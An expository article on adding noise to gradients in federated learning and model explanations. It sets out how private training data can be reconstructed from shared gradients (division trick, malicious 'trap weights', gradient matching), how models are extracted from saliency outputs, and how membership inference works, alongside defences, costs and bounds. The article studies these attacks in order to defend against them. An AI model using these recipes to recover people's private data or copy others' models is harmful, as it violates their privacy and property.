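# Adding noise to gradients as a defence, and what the noisy gradients still reveal

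## What gradients are, who sees them and what they give away

Gradient noise is a defence in machine learning in which whoever computes a gradient adds random numbers to it before anyone else sees it. A gradient lists how fast the model's error would rise or fall if each adjustable number in the model, or in its input, changed slightly. Developers compute gradients constantly when they train neural networks, and mostly keep them on their own machines. But some systems are designed to send gradients to other parties, who can often use them to work out the private data behind them, or the model. The noise is meant to prevent this while keeping the gradient accurate enough for its legitimate use.

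How much noise that takes depends on how much a clean gradient contains. In the simplest cases it contains everything.

### Two gradients from one neuron

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 3, 2) and bias −1 turns the input (2, −1, 3) into 2 − 3 + 6 − 1 = 4. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is half the squared error. If the right answer is 6, this loss is ½ × (4 − 6)² = 2.

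The weights and the bias are the model's parameters, and the parameter gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to them. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 4 − 6 = −2. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is the input number that weight multiplies, and its derivative with respect to the bias is 1. Multiplying these derivatives gives −2 × (2, −1, 3) = (−4, 2, −6) for the weights and −2 for the bias. A training step subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from the parameters. With a multiple of 0.01, the neuron's output for the same input rises from 4 to 4.3 and the loss falls from 2 to about 1.45.

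The input gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed. Here it is −2 × (1, 3, 2) = (−2, −6, −4). Some researchers differentiate the model's output rather than its loss, which gives (1, 3, 2). *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) calls the first a loss-gradient and the second a logit-gradient. A logit is a classifier's raw score for one class.

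So the parameter gradient is a multiple of the input and can expose the data to anyone who obtains it, while the input gradient is a multiple of the weights and can expose the model.

### Who sees parameter gradients

Parameter gradients are shared mainly in federated learning, in which several clients train one model without pooling their data. A central server sends out the current model. Each client computes a gradient on its own data and returns it, and the server averages the gradients, updates the model and starts another round. Hospitals could train a model on their patients' records this way, and *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's phone keyboard among the real applications. In a common variant, federated averaging, each client takes several training steps before sending back the changed weights. The server can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the accumulated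 effect of several gradients.

Federated learning keeps the raw data on the client. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) calls this confidentiality rather than privacy, and notes that nothing in the design stops the updates from leaking information about the data.

The server is the obvious observer. It already has the model, and Du and colleagues count the gradient, the dimensions of the data and the number of examples among the things that any server has by default, so it lacks only the data itself. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) adds an eavesdropper on the connection and a fellow client who tries to reconstruct other people's data from the models that the server sends to clients.

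How much a server can learn from gradients depends partly on whether it follows the protocol. An "honest-but-curious" server does, and only analyses the gradients it receives, so clients have nothing to notice. A malicious server alters the model before sending it to clients, choosing weights or adding layers that make the returned gradients reveal more, but a client that inspects the model may notice the changes.

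### Who sees input gradients

The person who sees an input gradient is usually a customer with access to someone else's model. A company may deliberately provide gradients as explanations. The most basic saliency map, a picture of which parts of an input mattered to a decision, is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, observed that for a linear model this gradient is the weight vector, so a single explanation reveals the weights. For the neuron above, the customer reads off (1, 3, 2) and needs one ordinary prediction to work out the bias. For a network with one hidden layer of h neurons, Milli and colleagues proved that on the order of h log h queries are enough to reconstruct it, whatever the size of the input, provided the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent. Rebuilding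 a model from its answers is called model extraction. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe it as a threat to any model that people can query over the internet.

The same customer might instead want an adversarial input, such as a picture with changes that are too small to matter to a person but make the model misclassify it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which changes raise the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes one step along the signs of that gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and, as *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) explains, moves the input back into the permitted range after each one.

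A customer who is not given the gradient can still estimate it by changing one input number slightly, dividing the change in the loss by the change in the input, and repeating this for every other number. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, report that this naive method needs 268,204 queries to estimate a single gradient of Inception v3, an image classifier. Their own attack succeeded after an average of 1,100 to 1,900 queries, depending on how they measured the size of the change to the image. It needed far fewer queries because an adversarial input does not require an accurate gradient. When they set a random fifth of the gradient's signs correctly and left the rest to chance, so that about three in five were correct overall, a single step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. Adding a little noise to an input gradient is therefore unlikely to stop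 an attacker from using it.

### Dividing the input out of the gradient

The leak from parameter gradients can be even worse. The neuron's weight gradient was (−4, 2, −6) and its bias gradient was −2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2, −1, 3), which is exactly the input, so the observer could recover it without knowing the right answer or even the weights.

This works for any numbers. Write z = w·x + b for the neuron's output, where w is the weight vector, x the input and b the bias, and write L for the loss. By the chain rule,

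∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂z) · x and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z,

so x = (∂L/∂w) ÷ (∂L/∂b) whenever the bias gradient is not zero. The choice of loss, and whatever layers come after this neuron, affect only ∂L/∂z, and that cancels. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, warned early on that gradients could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server, and recovery from a single neuron or linear layer goes back to their work. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved that the input to any fully connected layer, meaning one in which every neuron takes in the whole input, is recoverable regardless of the rest of the network.

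Clients normally average their gradients over a batch of examples, and dividing the averaged weight gradient by the averaged bias gradient may not recover any of the examples. Suppose the batch also contains (0, 4, 1), for which the neuron outputs 13 when the right answer is 12. The averaged weight gradient is (−2, 3, −2.5) and the averaged bias gradient is −0.5. The quotient is (4, −6, 5), which matches no example in the batch.

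Many networks, however, pass each neuron's output through a function, ReLU, that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the second example is (1, −2, 0) instead, its weighted sum is −6, ReLU turns that into zero, and the example contributes nothing to the neuron's gradient. The average gradients are then (−2, 1, −3) for the weights and −1 for the bias, and their quotient is again the first example, (2, −1, 3). If a neuron responds to only one example in a batch, its gradient reveals that example, however large the batch.

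In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens by accident. They used batches of 100 images and untrained networks whose first layer had 1,000 fully connected neurons. Division alone recovered up to 26% of the images with zero error on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, about 22% on the larger photographs of ImageNet, and 6% on handwritten digits. Then, acting as a malicious server, they made a random half of each neuron's weights negative and the other half positive but somewhat smaller in magnitude, so that few inputs activated the neuron. With these "trap weights", the share of ImageNet images recovered rose from 21.8% to 45.7%.

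The risk depends on the network. Image classifiers rarely begin with a fully connected layer, and dividing the gradients of a later layer recovers only that layer's input, a processed version of the picture. A malicious server can insert a suitable layer at the front, but Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, consider such attacks impractical because clients can easily detect them. That seems right for a large, pointless extra layer, but less obviously so for attacks that leave the architecture unchanged, like the trap weights or the more recent attack in *ARES* (2026), designed for large batches. Du and colleagues think that wholesale changes to the weights are conspicuous too, though clients would have to check the weights to notice.

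### Guessing the input until the gradients agree

An honest-but-curious server facing an ordinary image classifier needs another method, and Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, supplied it. This is gradient inversion by matching. The attacker has the model and the client's gradient, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fill a dummy input and a dummy label with random numbers.
2. Run them through the model and compute the parameter gradient they would produce.
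3. Measure the squared distance between this dummy gradient and the real one.
4. Adjust the dummy input and label in the direction that shrinks the distance, and go back to step 2.

The single neuron shows why this should work. Suppose the attacker knows that the right answer is 6 and guesses the input (1, 1, 1). This guess would produce a weight gradient of (−1, −1, −1) and a bias gradient of −1, and their squared distance from the real gradients is 44. Moving the guess halfway to the true input, to (1.5, 0, 2), reduces the squared distance to about 16, and at the true input, (2, −1, 3), it is zero. In a deep network the attacker doesn't know the true input either, but can use the derivative of the distance with respect to the guess to work out which way to move.

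Zhu and colleagues recovered images almost identical to the originals from four datasets. They also attacked the language model BERT, starting from gibberish, and after 30 rounds of adjustment had reconstructed most of a sentence from a conference web page. But their conditions favoured the attacker. They used networks with random weights and replaced ReLU with a smoother function because the method needs second derivatives.

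Two scores are standard for comparing attacks that reconstruct images. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is computed from the mean squared error between the reconstructed pixels and the true ones. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals −10 × log₁₀(error) decibels, so an error of 0.01 gives 20 dB and each tenfold reduction in error adds 10 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and equals 1 for identical images. A higher score on either measure means the reconstruction is closer to the original.

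Geiping and colleagues ran the original attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images and measured a PSNR of 46 decibels on the small untrained network it was designed for, but only 7 on a trained ResNet, a deeper and more realistic design. They replaced the squared distance with the angle between the two gradients, and added a penalty for images with too much variation between neighbouring pixels. Their version scored only 18 on the small network, but on the trained ResNet it scored 14 and produced recognisable pictures. Those pictures even looked better than the ones from an untrained ResNet, which had scored 20. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) raise the same difficulty more generally in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, where they argue that a reconstruction can give away what a picture shows while scoring badly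 on PSNR and SSIM.

Researchers disagree about how far matching threatens federated learning in practice. Huang and colleagues found that the attack of Geiping and colleagues relied on knowing the labels and the averages that some networks compute over each private batch. Without those averages, it could not produce a recognisable version of a single high-resolution photograph. Guo and colleagues derived an error bound that grows with the square root of both the batch size and the image resolution, and Du and colleagues found that the attacks work only early in training. However, *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists later attacks that work on large batches, exploit leakage that builds up over several rounds, or target language models. On balance, matching looks like a fragile attack that keeps improving. The division trick works reliably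 where the network allows it, and a defence has to cope with both.

### Putting noise on top

A noisy gradient is the true gradient plus a random vector. The noise is usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and produces extreme values more often. In both cases the noise averages zero, so an attacker who collects many noisy copies of a gradient can average them to reduce the noise. The noise scale, σ, is the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate, and differential privacy offers a way to choose it with a provable privacy guarantee. Adding noise is one kind of gradient obfuscation. Yue and colleagues also use that term for the compression of parameter gradients, while *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applies it to defences that deprive attackers of usable input gradients.

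Suppose noise with σ = 1 turns the neuron's weight gradient into (−4.7, 2.4, −5.1) and its bias gradient into −1.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives roughly (3.9, −2, 4.3) instead of (2, −1, 3). All three values are wrong, but their signs and their order from smallest to largest are still correct.

Zhu and colleagues tested noise as a defence against their own attack, using a classifier that reached 76.3% accuracy on the CIFAR-100 image set without it. They labelled the noise by its variance, σ², but the levels given here are standard deviations, σ. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point and did not prevent the leak. At about 0.03, the attack still recovered the images, with some artefacts, and accuracy was 73.3%. At 0.1 the attack failed, but accuracy fell to 45.3%. Laplace noise gave similar results. That level of noise is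 safe only against this attack, which made no allowance for the noise.

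## How noise is added and why it is cheap

A client first computes the true gradient as usual, which for the neuron above is (−4, 2, −6) for the weights and −2 for the bias. It then draws one random number for each of these four values from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, say −0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. It multiplies each draw by the noise scale σ, adds the results to the gradient and sends the sums. With σ = 1, this gives the same noisy gradient as before, (−4.7, 2.4, −5.1) and −1.2. A network with 25 million parameters needs 25 million draws, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

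The main decision is the size of σ. In *TabLeak* (2022), clients used a fixed value. On the Adult census dataset, with batches of 32, a suitable value made the attack less accurate and lowered the trained network's accuracy by about 0.5%. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, instead based σ on the update the client was about to send. They took the 95th percentile of the update's absolute values, so that a few extreme values would not inflate the noise, and multiplied it by a constant, σ₀. Neither method limits how much one example can contribute to the gradient, so neither has a formal privacy guarantee.

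### Where the noise goes

Adding noise to a client's update protects the client's data from everyone who sees the update afterwards, including the server. Hatamizadeh and colleagues point out that this works with any training algorithm, because the client changes only the update it sends. A client can also add noise at every step of its local training, a method called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). This makes the model less likely to memorise private examples, but in Hatamizadeh and colleagues' experiments on chest X-rays, it hurt the shared model's accuracy more than adding noise to the update did.

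If the clients trust the server, it can add the noise itself after averaging their updates. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, 2026) calls this the central model, and uses "local model" for when each data source adds its own noise. Central noise protects clients from people who obtain the finished model, but not from the server, which has already seen the clean updates. However, it does much less damage to training than local noise. If 100 clients each add independent noise of scale σ to hide their own updates, the noise partly cancels, and their average contains noise of scale σ/10. A server that adds the noise after averaging needs only σ/100, because averaging has already shrunk each client's contribution a hundredfold.

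A model's owner can also add noise to the input, or to the activations (the outputs of the neurons inside the model). Every gradient that passes through the noisy part then becomes noisy. This can obstruct a customer who wants input gradients to craft adversarial inputs, but it also makes the model's predictions noisy. Some defences for federated learning also work on the activations. *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Soteria perturbs the features the network extracts from an image, and PRECODE adds a module to the network to obscure those features.

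Finally, a company that returns gradients as explanations can add noise to them and leave its predictions exact. The noise makes the model's weights harder to recover from the explanations, but a customer can still estimate the gradient from the predictions.

### The cost of noise and the cost of clipping

Drawing and adding the noise takes time proportional to the number of parameters. It requires no keys, extra messages or new architecture, and a noisy gradient takes up as many bytes as a clean one. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) reports that in each round of training, a client took 0.24 milliseconds to generate the noise and 0.05 milliseconds to add it. However, the model had only three parameters, so these times must be mostly fixed overhead.

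Ren and Zhang, in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, used a more realistic network, ResNet-18. One pass through the CIFAR-10 images took 84 seconds without a defence and 108 to 115 seconds with noise. Soteria took 9,349 seconds, more than two and a half hours.

Much of the computing time that people attribute to noise is spent on clipping, which scales a gradient down if its length exceeds a set limit. The usual privacy guarantees depend on clipping. Wei and colleagues measured it at 548 milliseconds, 92% of the total. Ordinary training computes the gradient of a whole batch at once, which graphics processors do well, but to clip each example's contribution, the client needs a separate gradient, or at least its length, for every example.

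*Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues, 2024) compared private with ordinary training on large image classifiers. With Opacus, the most widely used library for private training, training processed 2.6 to 8 times fewer examples per second. In one profile, the backward pass, which computes the gradients, went from 164 milliseconds to 681, while the clipping itself took only 27. Private training also needed more memory, so a processor that could handle 268 images at a time in ordinary training could handle only 35.

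Most of this overhead is avoidable. "Ghost clipping" computes the length of each example's gradient without storing the gradient, which roughly halved the slowdown and raised the number of images that could be processed at once from 35 to 257. An implementation in JAX, a different programming framework, was only about 1.2 times slower than ordinary training. A client that clips only its finished update, rather than each example's gradient, needs to compute only one length.

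### The cost of cryptography

The main alternatives hide individual updates without changing their total. With homomorphic encryption, clients encrypt their updates, the server adds them up in encrypted form, and the clients decrypt the result. Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FedML-HE*, measured what this costs with three clients:

| Model | Parameters | Computing time, plain | Computing time, encrypted | Data size, plain | Data size, encrypted |
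|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 5.4 s | 46.7 s | 98 MB | 1.58 GB |
| BERT | 109 million | 19.7 s | 136.9 s | 418 MB | 6.78 GB |
| Llama 2 | 6.7 billion | 40 min | 3.6 h | 13.5 GB | 417 GB |

Encrypting only the most revealing parameters reduced the time and data needed. For a Vision Transformer, an image model with 86 million parameters, encrypting a tenth of them took 31 seconds and 844 MB, compared with 113 seconds and 5.35 GB for encrypting them all. Without encryption, the model needed 18 seconds and 330 MB. A system designed around encryption can have even less overhead. *FedHENet* (2026) trains in a single round, and encryption made its messages 2.25 times larger and added less than 5% to the computing time.

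Secure aggregation can add much less overhead. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret and uses it to generate the same random numbers, one per parameter. One client adds these numbers to its update and the other subtracts them, so they cancel out when the server adds up the updates. Generating these numbers takes about as much work as generating noise. In *SecFD-FL* (2026), with five clients and 46,860 parameters, it took each client about 10 milliseconds per round. The clients exchanged 640 bytes of secrets at the start and sent no extra data after that.

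Jin and colleagues note that secure aggregation needs extra synchronisation and is sensitive to clients dropping out, since a missing client's masks no longer cancel. Protocols that avoid the extra synchronisation require clients to upload more data. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) describes a protocol that makes each client's upload about 12 times larger, and up to about 24 times larger for short updates. Wei and colleagues split each noisy update among several servers, none of which can read its own share, but with three servers this triples the upload.

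Guo, Huang and colleagues call the overheads of cryptography prohibitive for large networks. That seems fair for encrypting a whole language model, but not for using masks among a few reliable clients.

Cryptography does not replace noise. Huang and colleagues point out that a server can still try to invert the summed gradient after secure aggregation, and that a client can attack the model it gets back even if the updates were encrypted. But cryptography barely affects accuracy. Sharma and colleagues compared the two approaches on the health records of 660,427 people in Sweden, split between four counties, using very small models to predict cardiovascular disease. Encryption roughly matched the accuracy of training on pooled data. Noise needed less computing but made the predictions worse, particularly for logistic regression, the simpler of their two models.

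### Why training still works, and where it stalls

Training still works with noisy gradients because the noise averages to zero, so each update is correct on average. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step with clean gradients raised the neuron's output from 4 to 4.3, closer to the correct answer of 6. With the noisy gradient, the same step raises it to 4.28. Other draws of the noise would mostly give outputs between 4.26 and 4.34. These errors partly cancel over many steps and between clients. Wei and colleagues found that their model's error fell steadily as they increased the number of clients from two to six.

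But the errors never cancel completely. As the output approaches 6, the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise does not, so each step moves the output slightly away from 6 again. If training on this example continues with σ = 1 and the same learning rate, the loss fluctuates around an average of about 0.0027 instead of settling at zero. Doubling σ quadruples that average to about 0.011, while halving the learning rate roughly halves the average.

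Ren and Zhang give a general bound. Write η for the learning rate, and suppose that the loss curves upwards everywhere, with a curvature between c and l. Suppose also that the gradient g′ used for training points downhill on average, in the sense that ∇L · E[g′] ≥ μ‖∇L‖² for some positive μ. Finally, suppose that the variance of g′ is at most a constant M plus a term that shrinks with the true gradient. Then, if the learning rate is fixed and small enough, the expected gap between the loss and its minimum eventually falls to at most

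ηlM / (2cμ).

Zero-mean noise leaves the average gradient unchanged, so μ = 1. Independent noise of scale σ on each of d parameters has a total variance of dσ², which takes the place of M. The floor is therefore

ηldσ² / (2c).

The bound is proportional to the variance of the noise and to the number of parameters, d. Ren and Zhang's formula for noise leaves out d, but their definition of variance sums over all the parameters, so d should be included. For the neuron, noise matters only along the one direction that changes the output, so d = 1. Both curvatures along that direction are 15, which gives a bound of 0.005, about twice the actual figure.

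Training may get closer than the bound guarantees, and the bound does not cover real networks, whose loss does not curve upwards everywhere. Ren and Zhang extend it to such networks in a weaker form, which limits the average size of the gradient rather than the loss. They also observed that noisy gradients behaved much like clean ones early in training. Later, as the true gradients shrank, the fixed noise swamped them, and the angle between the noisy gradient and the true one grew. This can happen quickly. As the neuron's output rises from 4 to 5.9, the length of its gradient falls from 7.7 to below 0.4, while that of the noise stays at about 2.

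Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training lowers the floor, and many training schedules already do this. Ren and Zhang's schedule did, but noise at the lower of their two settings still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.2% to 87.1%. Another remedy is to shrink the noise as the update shrinks, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues do, or to vary it by layer or direction.

### The thresholds of 2019

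Zhu and colleagues made the first estimates of how much noise is enough to stop an attack. Their own attack worked at σ = 0.03 but failed at σ = 0.1. Noise at σ = 0.1 also cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 45.3%, and at σ = 0.32 accuracy was at most 1%, no better than guessing among the 100 classes.

These thresholds are easy to misquote because the experiment's labels are variances, but the paper's introduction recommends noise "with a scale higher than" 0.01. A variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1, so if "scale" meant standard deviation, the threshold would be ten times lower.

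Later attacks take more noise to stop. Ren and Zhang tested the 2019 attack alongside CI-Net, a 2023 attack that uses a neural network to generate the images. Their lower noise setting reduced the structural similarity between reconstructions and originals from 0.38 to 0.10 for the 2019 attack, but only from 0.99 to 0.94 for CI-Net. Four times as much noise reduced CI-Net's similarity to 0.29 and accuracy to 85.1%. In *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022), an attack on clients that take several training steps per round reconstructed 17.2% of the images despite Gaussian noise, which gave the best trade-off among the defences tested.

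The threshold also depends on the client. Hatamizadeh and colleagues simulated nine clients training on chest X-rays and started their attack from an average X-ray. For the eight clients with 8 to 512 images, the reconstructions resembled the originals less than the average X-ray did, even at the lowest noise levels. The ninth client trained on a single image. In most rounds, that image kept leaking until σ₀ reached about 25, which means noise 25 times as large as the 95th percentile of the values it was hiding.

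## How much signal survives the noise

Noise often fails to hide an image even when it is many times as large as the numbers it is added to, as it is on the single X-ray's update. A gradient has one dimension for each parameter, and in a space with millions of dimensions, almost all of the noise points in directions unrelated to the gradient. An attacker who knows which direction to look in can ignore the noise in all the others.

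### Noise length and noise along one direction

Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each of d coordinates has a length of about σ√d, because its squared length is the sum of d squared coordinates that average about σ² each. But along any one direction chosen in advance, the noise has standard deviation σ, whatever d is.

Suppose a network has 1,000,000 parameters, its gradient has length 1, and the noise added to each coordinate has standard deviation σ = 0.01. The noise vector then has length of about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, ten times that of the gradient. A typical coordinate of the gradient is about 0.001, a tenth of the noise added to it. The noisy gradient is nearly at right angles to the true one, with a cosine of about 0.1 between them. Along the direction of the true gradient, however, the signal is 1 and the noise is about 0.01, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 100, compared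 with 0.1 over the whole vector.

Adding noise can hurt training more than it hinders an attacker who knows the right direction. The lowest loss that training can reach rises with the squared length of the whole noise vector, dσ², while this attacker faces only the noise along that one direction, which has standard deviation σ.

### Checking a guess

The attacker doesn't know the direction in advance, but any guess about the private example supplies one. A matched filter multiplies the guessed example's gradient coordinate by coordinate with the noisy gradient, adds up the products and divides by the length of the guessed gradient. In the example above, the right guess gives a reading of 1, give or take 0.01, which is 100 standard deviations from zero, while an unrelated guess gives one within about 0.01 of zero.

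With σ = 1, the single neuron's noisy gradient was (−4.7, 2.4, −5.1) for the weights and −1.2 for the bias. The right guess, (2, −1, 3), would produce (−4, 2, −6) and −2. Multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the products gives 56.6, and dividing by the length of the guess's gradient, 7.7, gives a reading of 7.3. The input (0, 4, 1) with the right answer 12 would produce (0, 4, 1) and 1, for a reading of only 0.8. That 0.8 comes entirely from the noise, because the two clean gradients happen to be at right angles.

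An imperfect guess can still work. In the million-parameter example, a guess whose gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the true one still gives a reading of 10 standard deviations. Testing many wrong guesses also produces few false matches, because noise alone exceeds six standard deviations only about once in a billion tries.

The attacker has to supply the guesses that the filter tests. An attacker can list and test every possible postcode or diagnosis, but not every possible photograph. For photographs, the attacker needs a way to improve bad guesses.

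### Was this example in the batch?

Sometimes the attacker already has the example, such as a patient's record, and wants to know whether the client trained on it. This is membership inference. Suppose the attacker also knows the rest of the batch and subtracts its contribution, leaving a vector r. If the record would contribute c to the gradient, the logarithm of how much more probable r is with the record than without it is

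(r·c − ‖c‖²/2) / σ².

The only part of the likelihood ratio that depends on the noisy gradient is r·c, the sum of products that the matched filter computes. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more members at the same false-alarm rate than a threshold on this ratio. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) applies the lemma to finished models.

Other examples in the batch make the test harder, partly because averaging shrinks the target's contribution. In a batch of 100 whose gradients all have length 1, the target contributes only 0.01 to the average. With σ = 0.01, that is one standard deviation of the noise, compared with 100 if the target were the only example.

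The other examples also add variation to the reading, unless the attacker knows them. This matters because similar images tend to push the parameters in similar directions. If the gradients pointed in random directions, the effect would be tiny, since two random directions in a million dimensions are very nearly at right angles. Suppose the other gradients have cosines with the target's that average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reading is then about 0.100 without the target and 0.109 when the target replaces one of the others. The noise and the variation among the other examples each give the reading a standard deviation of 0.01, which combine to 0.014. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, so an attacker who starts with even odds would be right about 62% of the time.

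A better test gives more weight to directions in which the other examples vary little. In *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, Azize and Basu (2024) worked out how well the best test can do on an average of many data points, assuming for simplicity that the coordinates are independent. The answer depends on the target's Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction. The squared distance divided by the number of examples gives a leakage score, so unusual examples are much easier to detect than typical ones. Gaussian noise multiplies the score by the share of the total variance that comes from the data, so noise that doubles the variance halves the score. Azize and Basu also found that when an attacker tests for a similar example instead of the real one, the score depends on how well the two align.

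*Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) studies averaged gradients directly. Without added noise, the attacker's readings with and without a typical target in the batch are about √(d/n) standard deviations apart, where d is the number of parameters and n is the batch size. The target is therefore easier to detect when there are more parameters or the batch is smaller. The layer trained for CIFAR-10 in the paper has 650 parameters, so with a batch of 650 the gap is about one standard deviation.

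In Leemann and colleagues' formula, adding noise has the same effect as adding examples to the batch. If the client limits each gradient to length C and adds noise of scale σ to the average, the effective batch size rises from n to n + σ²n²/C². For a batch of 100 with C = 1 and σ = 0.1, it rises to 200. This seems to greatly understate the protection, because the target's contribution of 0.01 is only a tenth of the noise along its direction. They acknowledge that their treatment of noise could be tighter. Their attack matched the theory on simulated gradients. On real gradients, again without noise, the attacker had to estimate how gradients normally vary, and did worse than predicted.

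The same question arises for secure aggregation without noise, where only the other clients' updates hide what each client sent. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) measures how much information the total carries about one client's data. In *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), Ngo, Östman and colleagues gave the server an easier task, working out which of two known updates a client had sent. They found weak privacy after a single round and concluded that adding other updates hides a high-dimensional update poorly. This is plausible because, if other clients' updates vary mainly in a limited number of directions, two candidate updates will usually differ in some of the remaining ones, where a matched filter can tell them apart.

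### The most information a noisy gradient can carry

A defender would like a limit that holds for every attack, and information theory supplies one by treating the noisy gradient as a message sent over a noisy channel. It measures information in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A coordinate with signal variance s² and Gaussian noise variance σ² can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²) bits. For a given gradient length ‖g‖, the total over d coordinates is largest when the signal spreads evenly over all of them, which gives

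(d/2) · log₂(1 + ‖g‖²/(dσ²)) bits per release.

The table applies this to a gradient of length 1.

| Parameters | σ | Noise length | Cosine with true gradient | Matched filter, in standard deviations | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 100 | 1,730 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.71 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 100 | about 7,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | about 0.7 |

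In the first three rows, the noise vector gets longer and the cosine falls, yet the limit rises because having more parameters makes more gradients distinguishable. The limit levels off at ‖g‖²/(2σ² ln 2), or about 7,213 bits. The matched filter gives the same figure. Among M unrelated guesses, the highest false reading is about √(2 ln M) standard deviations, which reaches 100 only when M is about e⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 2 to the power of 7,213.

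A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 raw bits. The limit of 7,200 bits therefore rules out exact recovery of an arbitrary image of that size from one release. It may still allow a recognisable version of a photograph, which needs far fewer bits because neighbouring pixels are usually alike. At σ = 1, the limit of 0.7 bit allows little more than a weak hint.

However, a high limit does not show that an attack exists. To reach it, the sender would have to choose gradients that form a well-designed code, spread evenly in all directions, and the receiver would need unlimited computing power to decode them. Real gradients depend on the data the client happens to have and on a network that was not designed as a code. Two very different pictures may produce nearly the same gradient. Some of the bits may concern things the attacker already knows or doesn't care about. Even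 when only the right image fits the gradient, the attacker still has to find it.

A low limit is more useful because it constrains every attacker. Fano's inequality turns it into a limit on guessing. If the client's example is one of M equally likely candidates, an attacker's chance of identifying it is at most (I + 1)/log₂ M, where I is the information in bits. With 0.72 bits and 1,024 candidates, this is about 17%. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) applies this approach to data reconstruction. *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning* (2024) also considers exact recovery, but proposes measuring how much the noisy gradient improves the attacker's chance of guessing the secret. Neither approach fits photographs very well, since a slightly blurred copy can do as much harm as an exact one.

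### How precisely the input can be estimated

For photographs, a more natural question is how far off the attacker's estimate must be. Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of the noisy gradient responds to a small change in the private input. Let J be the table of derivatives of every gradient coordinate with respect to every input number. With Gaussian noise of scale σ, the Fisher information is the matrix

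JᵀJ / σ².

If changing a pixel alters the gradient a lot, an attacker can estimate that pixel accurately from the noisy gradient. The Cramér–Rao bound makes this precise by stating that the covariance of any unbiased estimate (one whose errors average out to zero) is at least as large as the inverse of the Fisher information.

For the neuron with input (2, −1, 3), JᵀJ has rows (11, 35, 16), (35, 151, 76) and (16, 76, 40). The diagonal of its inverse is (0.72, 0.50, 1.18), so with σ = 1, an unbiased attacker who knows the weights and the right answer has errors with standard deviations of at least 0.85, 0.71 and 1.09 on the three inputs. Division missed by 1.9, 1 and 1.3 in the draw shown earlier, so a better attack could exist, but not a precise one. With σ = 0.01, the bounds are a hundred times smaller.

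*Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (2021) proposed Fisher information as a measure of what a trained model reveals about its data. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022) extended it to training with noisy gradients in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*. Inverting the Fisher information matrix takes a lot of computation for images, so they used a simpler bound, the number of input values divided by the sum of the matrix's diagonal. This bound can be much weaker. For the neuron, it guarantees an average squared error of at least 0.015, while the full inverse guarantees at least 0.80.

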